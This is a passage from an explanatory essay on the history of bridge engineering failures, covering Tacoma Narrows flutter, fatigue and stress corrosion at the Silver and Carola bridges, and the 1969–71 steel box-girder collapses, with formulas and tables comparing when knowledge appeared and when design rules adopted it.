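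Resonance needs a push with its own regular rhythm, close to the rhythm of the bridge. The wind that morning was fairly steady, and gusts do not arrive exactly every five seconds. The better candidate is the train of vortices that any blunt object leaves behind it in a steady wind, first from one edge and then from the other. The rate at which they form is

*f* = *SU*/*D*

where *U* is the wind speed, *D* is the depth of the object, and *S* is a number that depends on its shape, about 0.11 for this deck. At 42 mph, or 61.6 feet per second, an 8-foot girder sheds about 0.85 vortices a second, which most accounts round to one. The deck was twisting 0.2 times a second. By the same formula, the vortices would have matched the twisting in a breeze of about 10 mph.

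In 1991 the engineers K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan cited this mismatch in an article criticising the textbooks. They also pointed out that resonance is strongest at one wind speed and weakens above it, whereas the twisting at Tacoma kept getting stronger as the wind rose. Olson and colleagues report that later work, including the user's guide to the film, accepts their argument.

Resonance, the textbook explanation, may account for the bridge's vertical bouncing in the months before it collapsed. Billah and Scanlan thought that vortices probably caused this bouncing by locking on to one of the deck's natural rhythms. But this kind of motion limits itself, because large movements upset the rhythm, so resonance does not explain the collapse.

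### From the federal report to Scanlan's coefficients

The federal government appointed three investigators: Othmar Ammann, the designer of the George Washington Bridge; Theodore von Kármán, the aerodynamicist whose work on columns came up in the discussion of Quebec; and Glenn Woodruff, a bridge engineer. Ammann was hardly neutral, since he had worked with Moisseiff for years and had designed the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, which was also oscillating. Their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Kármán and Woodruff, 1941), appeared in March, less than five months after the collapse.

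The investigators found that the bridge was strong enough for every static force, including wind, and that it fell because it was far too flexible. They thought turbulence in the wind had probably caused the vertical waves. They explained the twisting less fully. It probably started when a metal band fastening the deck to the north cable at mid-span slipped, and they wrote that twisting, once started, tends to grow in a high wind. This correctly describes flutter, but they gave no method for calculating the wind speed at which it would begin.

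They also concluded that engineers already knew enough to build a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span, and that research would make such bridges cheaper. The Quebec commissioners had said much the same about compression members.

In the same month, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, published a history of suspension bridges wrecked by wind. He wrote that the movements at Tacoma were not new and that "they had simply been forgotten."

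Aircraft engineers already had a theory of flutter, which Theodore Theodorsen had published in 1934 in *General Theory of Aerodynamic Instability and the Mechanism of Flutter*. A wing flutters when two kinds of motion, such as bending and twisting, feed each other. According to Theodorsen, the air would damp out either one alone. This holds for a thin wing with smooth flow around it, but a deck with flat vertical sides can flutter by twisting alone, so a bridge engineer who read the paper might have been wrongly reassured.

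Engineers had to test bridge shapes directly. Invention & Technology describes an advisory board of leading American bridge engineers that met from 1942 to 1954, while Farquharson and others ran wind-tunnel tests in Seattle. Archives West's *United States Public Roads Administration Advisory Board* lists von Kármán among its members. The researchers tested models of whole bridges and of short sections of deck, including the Golden Gate's.

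A model test can show that one design is safe, but it does not give a general method. Scanlan supplied one in 1971 with J. J. Tomko. An experimenter mounts a short section of deck on springs in a wind tunnel, sets it moving, and measures how fast the motion dies away or grows at each wind speed. These measurements give a set of coefficients, called flutter derivatives, for that shape. The one that matters most here, *A*₂*, gives the *a*₁ of the twisting equation:

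*a*₁ = *ρB*⁴*ωA*₂*/*J*

where *ρ* is the density of air, *B* is the width of the deck, and *J* measures how hard each foot of deck is to set turning. For a wing, *A*₂* stays negative. For a deck like Tacoma's it turns positive once the wind is fast enough.

The coefficient depends on the shape of the deck and on how many deck widths the wind travels during one swing. At Tacoma, each swing took five seconds, in which a 40 mph wind travelled about 7½ widths. If the deck had been stiff enough to swing in 2½ seconds, the wind would have needed to blow at 80 mph to travel the same number of widths. Doubling the rate of twisting thus roughly doubles the critical speed. A designer can now work out the critical speed from a test on a short section and then change the shape, stiffness or damping.

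### What is still disputed

Engineers broadly agree that the deck's own twisting drew the energy that destroyed it from the wind, but they disagree about how the twisting began. The federal investigators blamed the slipping band, because it divided the north cable into two unequal parts and so unbalanced the deck. Scanlan wrote only of "some fortuitous condition".

Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, propose that the structure alone can explain the change from bouncing to twisting. As a deck bounces, the tension in its cables rises and falls, and so does the deck's resistance to twisting. If the bounce is large enough, this regular change in stiffness can amplify a tiny twist, much as a child swings higher by standing and squatting at the right moments. Their model leaves out wind and damping. When they used Tacoma's dimensions in the model, vertical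 waves like those seen that morning became unstable and turned into twisting once they reached about 4 metres.

The size of the waves is a problem for this theory. Arioli and Gazzola say that 4 metres matches what observers saw, but Griggs gives 3 feet from trough to crest, less than a quarter of that. If the smaller figure is right, the waves fell well short of the model's threshold. Without wind, a structure also has no supply of new energy, so the theory can at most explain how the twisting started, not how it continued for an hour.

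Arioli and Gazzola do show that the aerodynamic explanations have gaps. The mathematician Joseph McKenna complained that Billah and Scanlan had explained small twisting motions that nobody saw, rather than the sudden switch from large vertical waves to twisting. The Danish engineer Allan Larsen thought they had failed to show how the vortices make the damping negative. He offered his own account, but others have objected that it does not fit the data at higher wind speeds.

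Designers do not need to settle this. If a deck has positive damping at every wind speed it will meet, any twisting dies away, regardless of what started it.

### The four dates

The replacement bridge opened in 1950, with open trusses 33 feet deep and gratings in the roadway to let the wind through. Engineers went back to Roebling's remedy two decades before they had Scanlan's coefficients. Wind-tunnel tests became normal for large suspension bridges during the 1950s, and the US government now requires them for bridges built with federal money.

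Provis published his observations on the Menai Bridge in 1841, which makes the adoption lag about 110 years. But engineers followed a workable rule for part of that time. Roebling was stiffening his decks against the wind by the 1850s, and his successors gradually abandoned the practice after 1909. The explanation lag runs to 1971, although by about 1950 a good wind-tunnel test could have shown that the design was unsafe.

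| | Flutter of a suspended deck |
|---|---|
| First published knowledge | By 1841 (Provis) |
| Collapse | 1940 |
| Accepted predictive explanation | 1971 (Scanlan and Tomko) |
| Routine design rule | 1950s (wind-tunnel tests) |
| Explanation lag | 31 years |
| Adoption lag | About 110 years |

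## The Silver Bridge, 1967: cracks that grow unseen

The four bridges discussed so far fell before they were two years old. The Silver Bridge, which carried a highway over the Ohio River at Point Pleasant, West Virginia, stood for 39 years and then fell in about a minute under rush-hour traffic. A small crack had grown inside one of its steel joints, where no inspector could see it. Engineers had been trying to understand such cracks since the 1840s, when locomotive axles began to snap.

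### Why railway axles broke

In May 1842 a locomotive axle broke near Versailles, and at least 50 people died. Axles like this one failed without bending first, under loads they had carried many thousands of times. The usual explanation, as Petroski describes it, was that long use turned fibrous wrought iron into weaker crystals. In an 1843 paper, the engineer William Rankine doubted this, because the crystals might have been there when the axle was new. He recommended changing an axle's diameter gradually instead of in abrupt steps.

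Rankine was right to doubt the theory. Iron consists of crystals from the start, and a crack that crosses the iron without stretching it exposes the crystals. But the theory survived for the rest of the century, helped by the Royal Commission on the Dee collapse, which reported "a peculiar crystalline fracture" in girders it had loaded repeatedly. An engineer who believed the theory would look for better iron, though a smoother shape might have helped more.

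The French engineer Jean-Victor Poncelet wrote in 1839 that even perfect springs suffer "fatigue" in time. In 1854 Frederick Braithwaite presented a paper on the fatigue of metals to British engineers. One of his examples was a cast-iron girder that broke after workers had repeatedly filled and emptied the brewery vat it supported.

August Wöhler, a Prussian railway engineer, replaced such anecdotes with measurements. He built machines that rotated a loaded axle, so that every turn stretched and then squeezed each part of its surface. By 1870 he had shown that iron and steel can break at stresses far below their ordinary strength if the stress recurs often enough. The range from the lowest to the highest stress mattered more than the highest stress alone, and below a certain range the axles seemed to last indefinitely.

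A designer could use Wöhler's results to predict how long a similar part would last, but not what would happen to a part that was already cracked. The results also did not explain what was happening in the metal. In 1903 James Ewing and J. C. W. Humfrey polished pieces of iron and examined them under a microscope at intervals during a repeated-load test. They saw fine lines appear where layers within the crystals had slipped, and some of those lines then become cracks.

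### How large a crack has to be

In 1913 the engineer Charles Inglis calculated how a hole concentrates the stress in a plate. For an elliptical hole lying across the direction of pull, the stress at its tips is 1 + 2*a*/*b* times the average, where *a*/*b* is the ratio of its length to its width. A hole ten times as long as it is wide raises the stress at its tips to 21 times the average. Real cracked plates can carry some load, although the formula implies that a perfectly sharp crack would raise the stress without limit, so that the slightest load would break the plate.

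A. A. Griffith, who worked at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, resolved this in 1920 by considering energy instead of stress. A stretched plate stores energy like a spring. A crack of length 2*a* releases some of it, an amount equal to πσ²*a*²/*E* for each unit of thickness, where σ is the stress and *E* the stiffness. Making the two new surfaces uses up 4*a*γ, where γ is the energy needed per unit of surface. The crack can run once a little extra length releases as much energy as it uses, which happens at

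σ = √(2*E*γ/π*a*)

Longer cracks therefore need less stress to grow. This theory worked for glass, but it greatly underestimated the strength of steel, because steel deforms around the tip of a crack, which absorbs far more energy than creating the new crack surfaces does. The problem became urgent in the Second World War, when welded cargo ships cracked in cold seas and some broke in two.

George Irwin, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, put the theory into its modern form in 1957. He showed that one number, the stress intensity *K*, describes the stresses around the tip of any sharp crack. For a crack of depth *a* at the edge of a wide plate,

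*K* = 1.12σ√(π*a*)

The crack runs when *K* reaches the toughness of the material, *K*c, which a laboratory can measure by breaking a cracked sample. Rearranging the formula gives the critical crack size:

*a*c = (1/π) × (*K*c/1.12σ)²

Suppose the stress is 50,000 pounds per square inch, the most that the Silver Bridge's designers allowed in its chains. A brittle steel might have a toughness of 40 ksi√in (thousand pounds per square inch times the square root of an inch), and a tough one 150. The critical crack is then 0.16 inches deep in the brittle steel and 2.3 inches deep in the tough one.

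The stress matters just as much, because it is also squared in the formula. At 20,000 pounds per square inch, the brittle steel could tolerate a crack an inch deep. Designers are tempted to allow a higher stress in a stronger steel, and unless that steel is also tougher, a smaller crack will break it.

It remained to calculate how quickly a crack reaches the critical size. Paul Paris, a young American engineer, proposed that its growth with each load depends on the range of *K* between the load's highest and lowest points:

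d*a*/d*N* = *C*(Δ*K*)^*m*

Here *N* is the number of load cycles, and *C* and *m* come from tests. For bridge steel, *m* is about 3. Leading journals rejected the idea, and Paris first published it in a small university magazine in 1961. He and Fazil Erdogan followed with a fuller paper in 1963.

Suppose each heavy truck changes the stress by 10,000 pounds per square inch, 1,000 of them cross each day, and *C* has a value typical of bridge steel. A crack 0.1 inches deep would then reach the brittle steel's limit of 0.16 inches in about 15 months. It would take nearly five years to reach the tough steel's limit, so inspectors would have more time to look for it, and by then it would be larger and far easier to find.

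### Eyebar 330

The Silver Bridge had neither advantage. Its designer, J. E. Greiner, had planned an ordinary suspension bridge with wire cables. The American Bridge Company won the contract in 1927 and persuaded Greiner and the owners that chains would be safe and cheaper, as Griggs (2022) recounts in *Silver Bridge Failure 1967 (aka Point Pleasant Bridge)*. The chains consisted of eyebars, long flat bars with a hole, or eye, at each end. A steel pin 11 inches thick passed through the eyes and joined each link to the next.

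The company's new heat-treated steel, which broke at 105,000 pounds per square inch, was so strong that each link needed only two bars, 2 inches thick and 12 inches deep. An earlier design for the Manhattan Bridge had used up to 20 per link. A panel of engineers had favoured chains for that bridge in 1903, partly because inspectors could reach every part of them. At Point Pleasant, inspectors could see the outside of the bars but not the inner surfaces of the eyes. They examined the bridge in 1955, 1961 and 1965 and judged it safe each time.

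At about five o'clock on 15 December 1967, the lower side of an eye snapped on eyebar 330, in the north chain just west of the Ohio tower. The upper side stretched and tore, separating the bar from its pin, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge*. The other bar in the link then slid off the pin, and the chain parted. The chains held the towers upright on their rockers, so the entire suspended bridge came down. Thirty-one vehicles fell with it, and 46 people died.

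The investigators laid out the wreckage in a field and found a crack roughly a tenth of an inch deep on the inside of the broken eye. It had probably started at a rust pit. They calculated that the crack was large enough for the ordinary stress in the bar to break the steel, without any jolt from traffic. This agrees with the figures above for a brittle steel, since stress is higher beside a hole than in the rest of the bar. FreightWaves' *The deadliest bridge collapse in modern history* adds that the temperature was near freezing, which made the steel more brittle.

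Two processes had enlarged the crack over 40 years. In stress corrosion, a steady pull and a chemical attack together extend a crack that neither would extend alone. In corrosion fatigue, repeated pulls extend the crack, and corrosion makes each pull do more damage. The NTSB could not determine which process had contributed more.

It found that in 1927 engineers did not know that either process could occur in this class of steel in ordinary country air. Both processes were already known in other conditions. D. J. McAdam, an American metallurgist, had published tests of corrosion fatigue in steel in running water in 1926, and brass cartridges were well known to crack from stress corrosion when exposed to ammonia. But a bridge designer had little reason to connect these cases with an eyebar in West Virginia.

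The decision to use only two bars is harder to excuse. Greiner did not need to know about stress corrosion to ask what would happen if a bar broke. The NTSB thought the bridge might have survived the loss of one bar if each link had had three or more. A court ruled that the state highway department could not have foreseen the collapse, but in 1973 Greiner and the American Bridge Company paid $950,000 to settle claims against them.

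### Inspection, fatigue categories and redundancy

Until then the United States had no national system for inspecting bridges. Congress ordered one in 1968, and the standards came into force on 27 April 1971. They required an inspection every two years for bridges longer than 20 feet. At first they covered only federally aided highways, although the NTSB pointed out that most older bridges were on other roads. Congress extended them to all public roads in 1978.

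Regular inspection would not have saved the Silver Bridge. The NTSB concluded that its crack was too small and well hidden for any method then available to find without taking the joint apart. The first inspectors' manual relied mainly on eyesight, according to a thesis quoted in *Silver Bridge Collapse*, a compilation of accounts of the disaster. Nobody could rule out a similar crack in a bridge of the same design upstream at St. Marys, so the authorities closed and demolished that bridge.

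The NTSB also asked the government to find out which steels were prone to slow crack growth and how large a crack each could tolerate. Design rules changed in two ways during the 1970s.

One change concerned welds. John Fisher and his colleagues at Lehigh University, in Pennsylvania, loaded several hundred welded beams until they cracked. They found that a beam's life depends mainly on the type of welded detail and the range of stress, and hardly at all on the strength of the steel. A weld contains tiny flaws from the day it is made, so most of its life consists of crack growth, which Paris's law describes. With *m* equal to 3, the law makes the number of loads a detail can survive

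*N* = *A*/*S*³

where *S* is the range of stress and *A* depends on the detail. In 1974 the American bridge code adopted categories that gave each common detail its own curve. At a range of 10,000 pounds per square inch, a long weld running along a beam lasts about 12 million loads, while the end of a plate welded onto a flange lasts about 1.1 million. The designer only has to look up the category and count the trucks.

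The other change concerned redundancy, meaning a second path for the load if one part breaks. A 1978 guide specification required tougher steel and stricter welding for "fracture-critical" members, those whose failure would probably bring down the bridge. Engineers can apply these requirements without knowing why a crack might grow.

Inspectors still missed problems. They visited a bridge over the Mianus River in Connecticut in 1982, and the next year part of it fell, killing three people, after rust pushed apart a pin-and-hanger joint.

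### The Carola Bridge, 2024

More than half a century later, stress corrosion also brought down part of the Carola Bridge in Dresden, Germany. The bridge had three parallel decks across the Elbe, two for road traffic and one for trams. Nobody was on the tram deck when it broke over a river pier and fell into the water at 2:58 a.m. on 11 September 2024.

The bridge was made of prestressed concrete. Concrete is weak in tension, so the builders ran bundles of steel wire, called tendons, through ducts in the deck and stretched them tight to keep the concrete squeezed together. They then filled the ducts with mortar, which protected the wires but hid them from view.

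The city commissioned an investigation from the engineering firm MKP under Steffen Marx, a professor in Dresden. MKP's *Gutachten zur Ursache des Teileinsturzes* (2025) names stress corrosion as the sole cause. In this form of stress corrosion, moisture reacts with the steel and releases single hydrogen atoms, which enter the metal and make it brittle. Pschenitzka (2025), in *Spannungsrisskorrosion (SpRK)*, lists three conditions that must all be present for the process to start: a susceptible steel, tension in the steel, and a corrosive environment.

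The builders had used a heat-treated wire from a steelworks at Hennigsdorf, near Berlin, that proved very prone to such cracking. They had also left some tendons stretched but without mortar while they built the middle of the span, and water probably condensed in the ducts. Galvanotechnik's *Corrosion of the Carola Bridge* reports that some broken wires had mortar on their fracture surfaces, so they must have snapped before or while the ducts were filled, more than 50 years before the collapse. Of the first 37 wire samples tested, 25 had cracks. At the break, over two thirds of the tendons in the deck slab had at most a fifth of their steel intact.

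Decades of tram traffic had lengthened the cracks through fatigue. After two unusually hot weeks, a sudden drop in temperature that night bent the deck, and the last tram added its load. *Carolabrücke in Dresden* (Marx, 2025) attributes the final break to this combination.

Unlike Greiner, the city's engineers knew about the danger, at least in general. Specialists had known since the 1990s that the Hennigsdorf wire was prone to stress corrosion. Official guidance from 1993, which the transport ministry revised in 2011, required a calculation to show whether a bridge would give warning. It has three steps:

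1. Work out how much of the tendon steel would have to fail before the concrete cracked in everyday use.
2. Subtract that amount from the total.
3. Check whether the remaining steel, together with the ordinary reinforcing bars, could still carry the full load. Under the 2011 version, it must do so with a safety factor of more than 1.1.

If a bridge can give warning before it fails, visible cracks should appear while it is still safe. Ministerium für Verkehr Baden-Württemberg's *Umgang mit Spannbetonbrücken bei Gefahr von Spannungsrisskorrosion* (2024) confirms that the 2011 version requires road authorities to check every bridge that might be at risk.

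The Carola Bridge passed in 1996. Inspectors found very fine cracks across the deck in 2000, and the cause seemed harmless. Creep, the slow shortening of concrete under a constant load, had made the deck sag for years and could also explain the cracks. The calculation had led the engineers to expect larger cracks if the wires were failing.

The cracks had stayed small because so much steel ran over the pier that losing some of it hardly stretched the rest, and because a crossbeam passed part of the load to the neighbouring deck. Many were less than 0.2 millimetres wide, within the permitted limit. The neighbouring deck had helped to hold up the tram deck, but it had also hidden the damage. Redundancy can therefore make a hidden crack more dangerous if nobody notices that the first load path has failed.

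Nobody had opened the ducts in the tram deck to look inside. MKP's *Stellungnahme zu „Carolabrücke hätte längst gesperrt werden müssen!“* (2024), a letter to the mayor, explains that engineers had expected to learn too little from opening them to justify the damage it would cause. In July 2026 prosecutors found no grounds for a criminal case. Staatsanwaltschaft Dresden's *Einsturz der Carolabrücke in Dresden* (2026) notes that the rules had not required listening for breaking wires, the only method that reliably detects them.

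### Can engineers predict stress corrosion?

They can predict where it may occur, because the three conditions identify the bridges at risk. Designers can avoid those conditions in new bridges. Since about 2000, German builders have placed tendons in greased plastic tubes inside the hollow deck, where inspectors can reach and replace them if necessary. Pschenitzka expects the problem to stay mostly in bridges built between 1960 and 2000.

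Experts cannot predict when an existing bridge will fail, and they disagree even about what happens after the ducts are filled with mortar. According to Galvanotechnik, the alkaline mortar stops the corrosion, and only fatigue then extends the cracks. Pschenitzka thinks that stress corrosion continues once it has started. If Galvanotechnik is right, engineers could in principle use Paris's law to calculate a bridge's remaining life, but they would need to know the depth of the cracks in thousands of hidden wires.

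Taking a few samples does not solve this, because the damage can vary greatly within less than a metre. In December 2024 engineers took wires from the underside of the Agra Bridge near Leipzig, which contains the same steel, and found only moderate damage. In November 2025 they opened five tendons from above and found broken wires in two of them. *Agra-Brücke Markkleeberg* (Sächsisches Staatsministerium für Infrastruktur und Landesentwicklung, 2025) reports that the state dropped its estimate that the bridge would last ten more years and banned vehicles over 3.5 tonnes. The state's expert said he could no longer calculate whether the bridge was safe.

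Detection has improved more than prediction. Acoustic sensors pick up the sound of a wire snapping, which shows how quickly the damage is growing but not how many wires had already broken. Magnetic scanners can find earlier breaks through up to 25 centimetres of concrete. Pschenitzka recommends using both methods. Ritter, Zeidler and colleagues (2026) explain that engineers did not know how badly damaged the two surviving decks of the Carola Bridge were, so they monitored the decks by sound until the city decided their future. The city later demolished both.

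About 1,000 German bridges need checking, and 19 in Saxony contain the Hennigsdorf wire. One of them, built in 1979 to carry a main road over a railway, had to close in December 2024, and the road authority LASuV had it demolished. ntv's *Brücke in Dresden droht einzustürzen* (2026) reports that another Dresden bridge closed in June 2026 because it was in danger of collapse. MKP wrote in 2025 that officials were revising the assessment rules.

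### The four dates

Fatigue and fracture have an explanation lag of zero, because Irwin and Paris had published their theories before the Silver Bridge fell. Those theories would have shown that a tiny crack could destroy the bridge, but only to someone who suspected there was one. Even today, no theory can predict from a bridge's drawings how fast corrosion will enlarge a crack.

The adoption lag for fatigue depends on whether a partial rule counts. After Wöhler's tests, some bridge specifications lowered the permitted stress in members that are alternately stretched and squeezed, almost a century before the categories of 1974. For corrosion, the lag is measured to the rules on fracture-critical members, which make a crack less likely to bring down a bridge but do not stop it from growing. In Germany, stress corrosion first appeared in the technical literature in 1968, and the binding instruction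 that covered Hennigsdorf wire came 43 years later.

| | Fatigue | Brittle fracture from a crack | Cracking driven by corrosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published knowledge | By 1839 (Poncelet) | 1920 (Griffith) | 1926 (McAdam) |
| Collapse | 1967 | 1967 | 1967 |
| Accepted predictive explanation | 1963 (Paris and Erdogan) | 1957 (Irwin) | None yet for the timing |
| Routine design rule | 1974 | 1978 | 1978 |
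| Explanation lag | 0 years | 0 years | 59 years so far |
| Adoption lag | About 135 years | 58 years | 52 years |

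## Steel box-girder bridges, 1969–1971: thin plates with small imperfections

Between November 1969 and November 1971, four steel box-girder bridges failed during construction, in Vienna, at Milford Haven in Wales, in Melbourne and at Koblenz in West Germany. Three of them fell, and about 52 people died. In each bridge, thin steel plates buckled under compression. Engineers had known since 1891 how to calculate when a perfectly flat plate would buckle, but the plates in a welded bridge are never perfectly flat.

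### Plates, stiffeners and diaphragms

A box girder is a hollow steel beam with flanges at the top and bottom and webs at the sides. The road runs along the top flange. A closed box resists twisting much better than an open girder. *Steel Box Girder Bridges* (Lally, 1973) traces the modern form to Germany after the Second World War, when engineers had many bridges to replace and little steel. By 1971 Britain had 49 such bridges under construction and 30 more in design.

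Designers saved steel by making the flanges wide and thin. They divided the plates into narrow panels by attaching ribs called stiffeners. Diaphragms, which are plates across the inside of the box, keep it in shape and pass its weight to the bearings on each pier.

In 1891 the British mathematician George Bryan, who was thinking of ships' sides, worked out when a flat panel buckles. For a long panel that its stiffeners hold in line along both edges, the stress is

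*σ*cr = 4 × π²*E*/(12(1 − *ν*²)) × (*t*/*b*)²

Here *t* is the thickness of the panel, *b* its width between stiffeners and *E* the stiffness of the steel. The number *ν*, about 0.3 for steel, measures how much the metal bulges sideways when squeezed. The panel's length does not appear because a long panel buckles into a row of waves, each about as long as the panel is wide.

For a panel 30 inches wide and half an inch thick, with *E* at 30 million pounds per square inch, the width is 60 times the thickness and the formula gives a critical stress of about 30,000 pounds per square inch. If the plate is only a quarter of an inch thick, the critical stress is about 7,500. Halving the thickness therefore quarters the critical stress, and because the panel also has half as much steel, it buckles at an eighth of the load. A stiffener along the middle of the thin panel would halve its unsupported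 width and bring the critical stress back to about 30,000.

### Why real plates differ from the formula

A panel can go on carrying load after it buckles. Its middle bulges and takes little more load, but the strips beside the stiffeners stay nearly straight. In 1932 Theodore von Kármán, later one of the Tacoma investigators, suggested treating the panel as if only part of its width carried load, at the yield stress *σ*y. That part is √(*σ*cr/*σ*y) of the full width, where *σ*cr is the buckling stress. For steel that yields at 36,000 pounds per square inch, the quarter-inch panel keeps 46 per cent of its width and can carry an average of about 16,000 pounds per square inch, more than twice its buckling stress. The half-inch panel should reach 33,000.

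George Winter, at Cornell University, tested plates in the 1940s and found that they held less than von Kármán's formula predicted. His correction, in its later form, multiplies von Kármán's fraction by 1 − 0.22√(*σ*cr/*σ*y). With it, the calculated failure stress of the thin panel is about 15,000, still twice its ideal buckling stress, but that of the thicker panel is about 26,000, below its ideal buckling stress. The Federal Highway Administration's *Proposed Design Specifications for Steel Box Girder Bridges* (1980) describes the same pattern in later research, with very slender plates stronger than the elastic theory predicts and stockier ones weaker than the American design rules assumed.

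One cause of the loss is that every plate and stiffener starts with a slight bow, which grows under compression, as in the columns at Quebec. Compression multiplies the bow by roughly 1/(1 − *σ*/*σ*cr), so it doubles at half the critical stress and reaches five times its original size at 80 per cent. The extra bending can make the steel yield before the average stress reaches the ideal value.

Welding is the other cause. A weld shrinks as it cools, but the cold plate around it resists, which leaves the steel beside the weld in tension and the rest of the panel in compression. If strips making up a tenth of the width are in tension at 36,000 pounds per square inch, the other nine tenths must be in compression at 4,000 before the bridge carries any load.

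These defects matter most in the stiffeners. In a wide flange, the webs are too far apart to support the middle, so each stiffener and its strip of plate behave much like a separate column and have little strength left once they bow. Designers sized stiffeners using the ideal theory, which suggested that the stiffeners would stay straight until the flange failed. At a London meeting in March 1971, the Belgian engineer Charles Massonnet concluded from tests that stiffeners needed to be four or five times as stiff as the theory required.

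### Vienna and Milford Haven

Builders extended Vienna's Fourth Danube Bridge from both sides, and the two arms met on the warm afternoon of 6 November 1969. The heat had made the arms sag, so the builders shortened the top by 0.6 inches to fit them together. Engineers Ireland explains that as the steel cooled that evening, the top flange went into tension and the bottom flange into compression. Lowering the inner supports would have relieved these stresses, but the builders had put that off until the next day. The bottom flange buckled in three places. The bridge stayed up, and according to Lally the repairs added only 3.5 per cent to its cost.

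The builders at Milford Haven were cantilevering the bridge, fixing each new section to the end of the last and leaving the arm unsupported until it reached the next pier. This strains a bridge in a way that ordinary traffic does not. If the bridge weighs *w* per foot and the span is *L*, the bending moment at the root of an unsupported arm that reaches all the way across is *wL*²/2. In a finished bridge with many equal spans, the same weight causes a moment of only *wL*²/12 over each pier, a sixth as much.

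On 2 June 1970 the arm was more than 200 feet long when the diaphragm over its pier buckled. A support diaphragm must withstand more than an ordinary panel. The webs load it at its edges while the bearings push up from below, so it is squeezed, sheared and bent at once. The arm folded at the pier and came down between two houses in the village of Pembroke Ferry, killing four workers. BBC News' *Cleddau Bridge disaster* reports that the diaphragm was not thick enough.

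The British inquiry, led by the physicist Alec Merrison, also blamed the diaphragm. Its members were troubled that engineers had applied the accepted checks to a structure that could not bear its specified loads and had found nothing wrong. The designers did not understand how such diaphragms behave, and the codes contained little guidance.

### West Gate

Freeman Fox & Partners, the London firm that designed the Milford Haven bridge, had also designed the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne. It called the Milford Haven collapse a once-in-a-lifetime event, but it rechecked the Melbourne design and recommended adding 160 tons of steel. It also asked an associated firm in London for an "independent" check. In September 1970 the associated firm warned of excessive stress in some of the joints. Its final report arrived after the West Gate Bridge had collapsed (Charrett 2009, *Contractual lessons from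 construction failures*).

The contractor had chosen to build each 367-foot steel span as two halves, split along the centre line, to make them light enough to lift. This left about 10 feet of the top flange sticking out from each half with no web to hold its inner edge. Freeing one edge of a long panel reduces the coefficient in Bryan's formula from 4 to about 0.43, so the panel buckles at roughly a ninth of the stress. The flange had stiffeners, but they were weak at the joints. Every 52 feet, only a flat plate, thinner in section and set off to one side, bridged a 12½-inch gap between lengths of stiffener.

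On the east side of the river, the free edge of one half-span buckled by 15 inches as soon as the builders lifted it off its trestles. They could have put it back and repaired it on the ground, but they raised it some 160 feet to the top of the piers and straightened it there. They took bolts out of a joint across the flange, let the overlapping plates slide until they lay flat, and bolted them together again.

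On the west side, the builders braced the free edges, and both halves went up without buckling. But one half sat about 4½ inches higher than the other, too much for the jacks to correct, so they loaded the high side with concrete blocks. Engineers Ireland gives the blocks' weight as 51 tonnes, while Create Digital mentions ten blocks of eight tonnes each. The blocks closed the gap but also buckled the top flange across its width.

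Work on the span stopped for about a month. On 15 October the builders tried the method that had worked on the east side, although this buckle was larger and the blocks were still in place. The top flange was in compression, and each bolt they removed left less steel to carry the compression. Jack Hindshaw, the designers' resident engineer, came to look, grew worried and telephoned another engineer for advice. He was heard to wonder, "Shall I get the bods off?" The builders had removed 37 bolts, or about 30 by Charrett's account, when the span fell at 11:50, almost immediately after the call. The collapse killed 35 people, including Hindshaw.

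The Royal Commission in Victoria agreed that removing the bolts had set off the collapse. But it put most of the blame on the designers, because the safety margin was too low in many approved stages of construction even without the blocks. It thought the finished bridge would also have been unsafe, even with the 160 tons of extra steel. The designers had no effective system for checking their work, so arithmetic errors went unnoticed until the inquiry. They also approved the contractor's calculations for lifting the spans without checking them, and never gave the contractor their own calculations, which it needed.

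### Koblenz, and how far ignorance was to blame

German builders had seemed to have avoided these problems until 10 November 1971, when a half-built bridge over the Rhine at Koblenz buckled midway along its cantilever. Engineers Ireland reports 13 deaths, while Firth's *Learning from history* reports 12. The designers had cut the stiffeners away from the bottom flange for about 18 inches at a joint to leave room for a weld.

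Euler's column formula, two centuries older than the bridge, is enough to show the danger. A strip of half-inch plate spanning an 18-inch gap has a slenderness ratio of 125, and if its ends are free to turn, it buckles at about 19,000 pounds per square inch. The half-inch thickness is illustrative. The real plate continued beyond the gap, which would have strengthened it, though any bow would have weakened it. Lally reports, however, that investigators later blamed ideal plate theory itself, judging it inadequate for very wide plates.

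Brady quotes Sibly and Walker's view that imperfections and welding stresses caused the box-girder failures. The Royal Commission on West Gate, however, found "no unexpected failure of new or untested material", only mistakes, miscalculations and poor communication (reproduced in Google Arts & Culture's *Utterly Unnecessary*). Scheer, who went to Koblenz after the collapse, argues in *Failed Bridges* (2010) that bad workmanship and a failure to think through possible accidents cause most bridge disasters, and that inaccurate analysis caused none of those in his book.

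Scheer's claim seems too strong for Milford Haven, where engineers lacked a reliable way to check the diaphragm. It fits West Gate better, because nobody needed a theory of imperfections to see that bolts should not be removed from a flange that had already buckled under load. Better theory might have led to a stronger flange, but it would not have made the designers check their calculations.

### What Fairbairn had found in 1845

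The iron tubes that Robert Stephenson planned for the River Conway and the Menai Strait had posed the same problem. According to Electric Scotland, William Fairbairn tested models for Stephenson at Millwall, London, in 1845. He broke 9 round tubes, 5 elliptical and 10 rectangular, most of them between 17 and 30 feet long. In almost every test, the top gave way in compression before the bottom was close to tearing.

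Fairbairn first thickened the top plate, then found that changing its shape worked better. In October he tried a rectangular tube with a corrugated top, which was nearly as strong in compression as the bottom was in tension. The final design had a row of rectangular cells along the top. The cell walls held the plates straight, much as stiffeners do. In 1846 he built a 75-foot model, one-sixth of full size, and loaded it until it broke. He replaced the damaged parts with plates of a different strength and broke it again, seven times in all.

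He published the results in 1849. Clark's two-volume *The Britannia and Conway Tubular Bridges* followed a year later and includes tests of iron plates and tubes under direct compression. The Britannia Bridge, over the Menai Strait, carried trains until a fire wrecked it in May 1970, ten days before the collapse at Milford Haven.

Few builders copied the tubes, which used a lot of iron and filled with smoke. When box girders came back a century later, their designers had Bryan's formula and so had less reason to test models until they broke. Warner Koiter, a Dutch engineer, had shown in his 1945 doctoral thesis that tiny imperfections can greatly weaken some structures, but he wrote it in Dutch, and few engineers outside the Netherlands read it until the 1960s.

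### The Merrison rules

The British government announced an inquiry on 5 November 1970, three weeks after West Gate. In the terms of reference, it asked for interim rules as well as an explanation (Hansard, 1970). Merrison's committee delivered the interim rules in June 1971, a year after Milford Haven.

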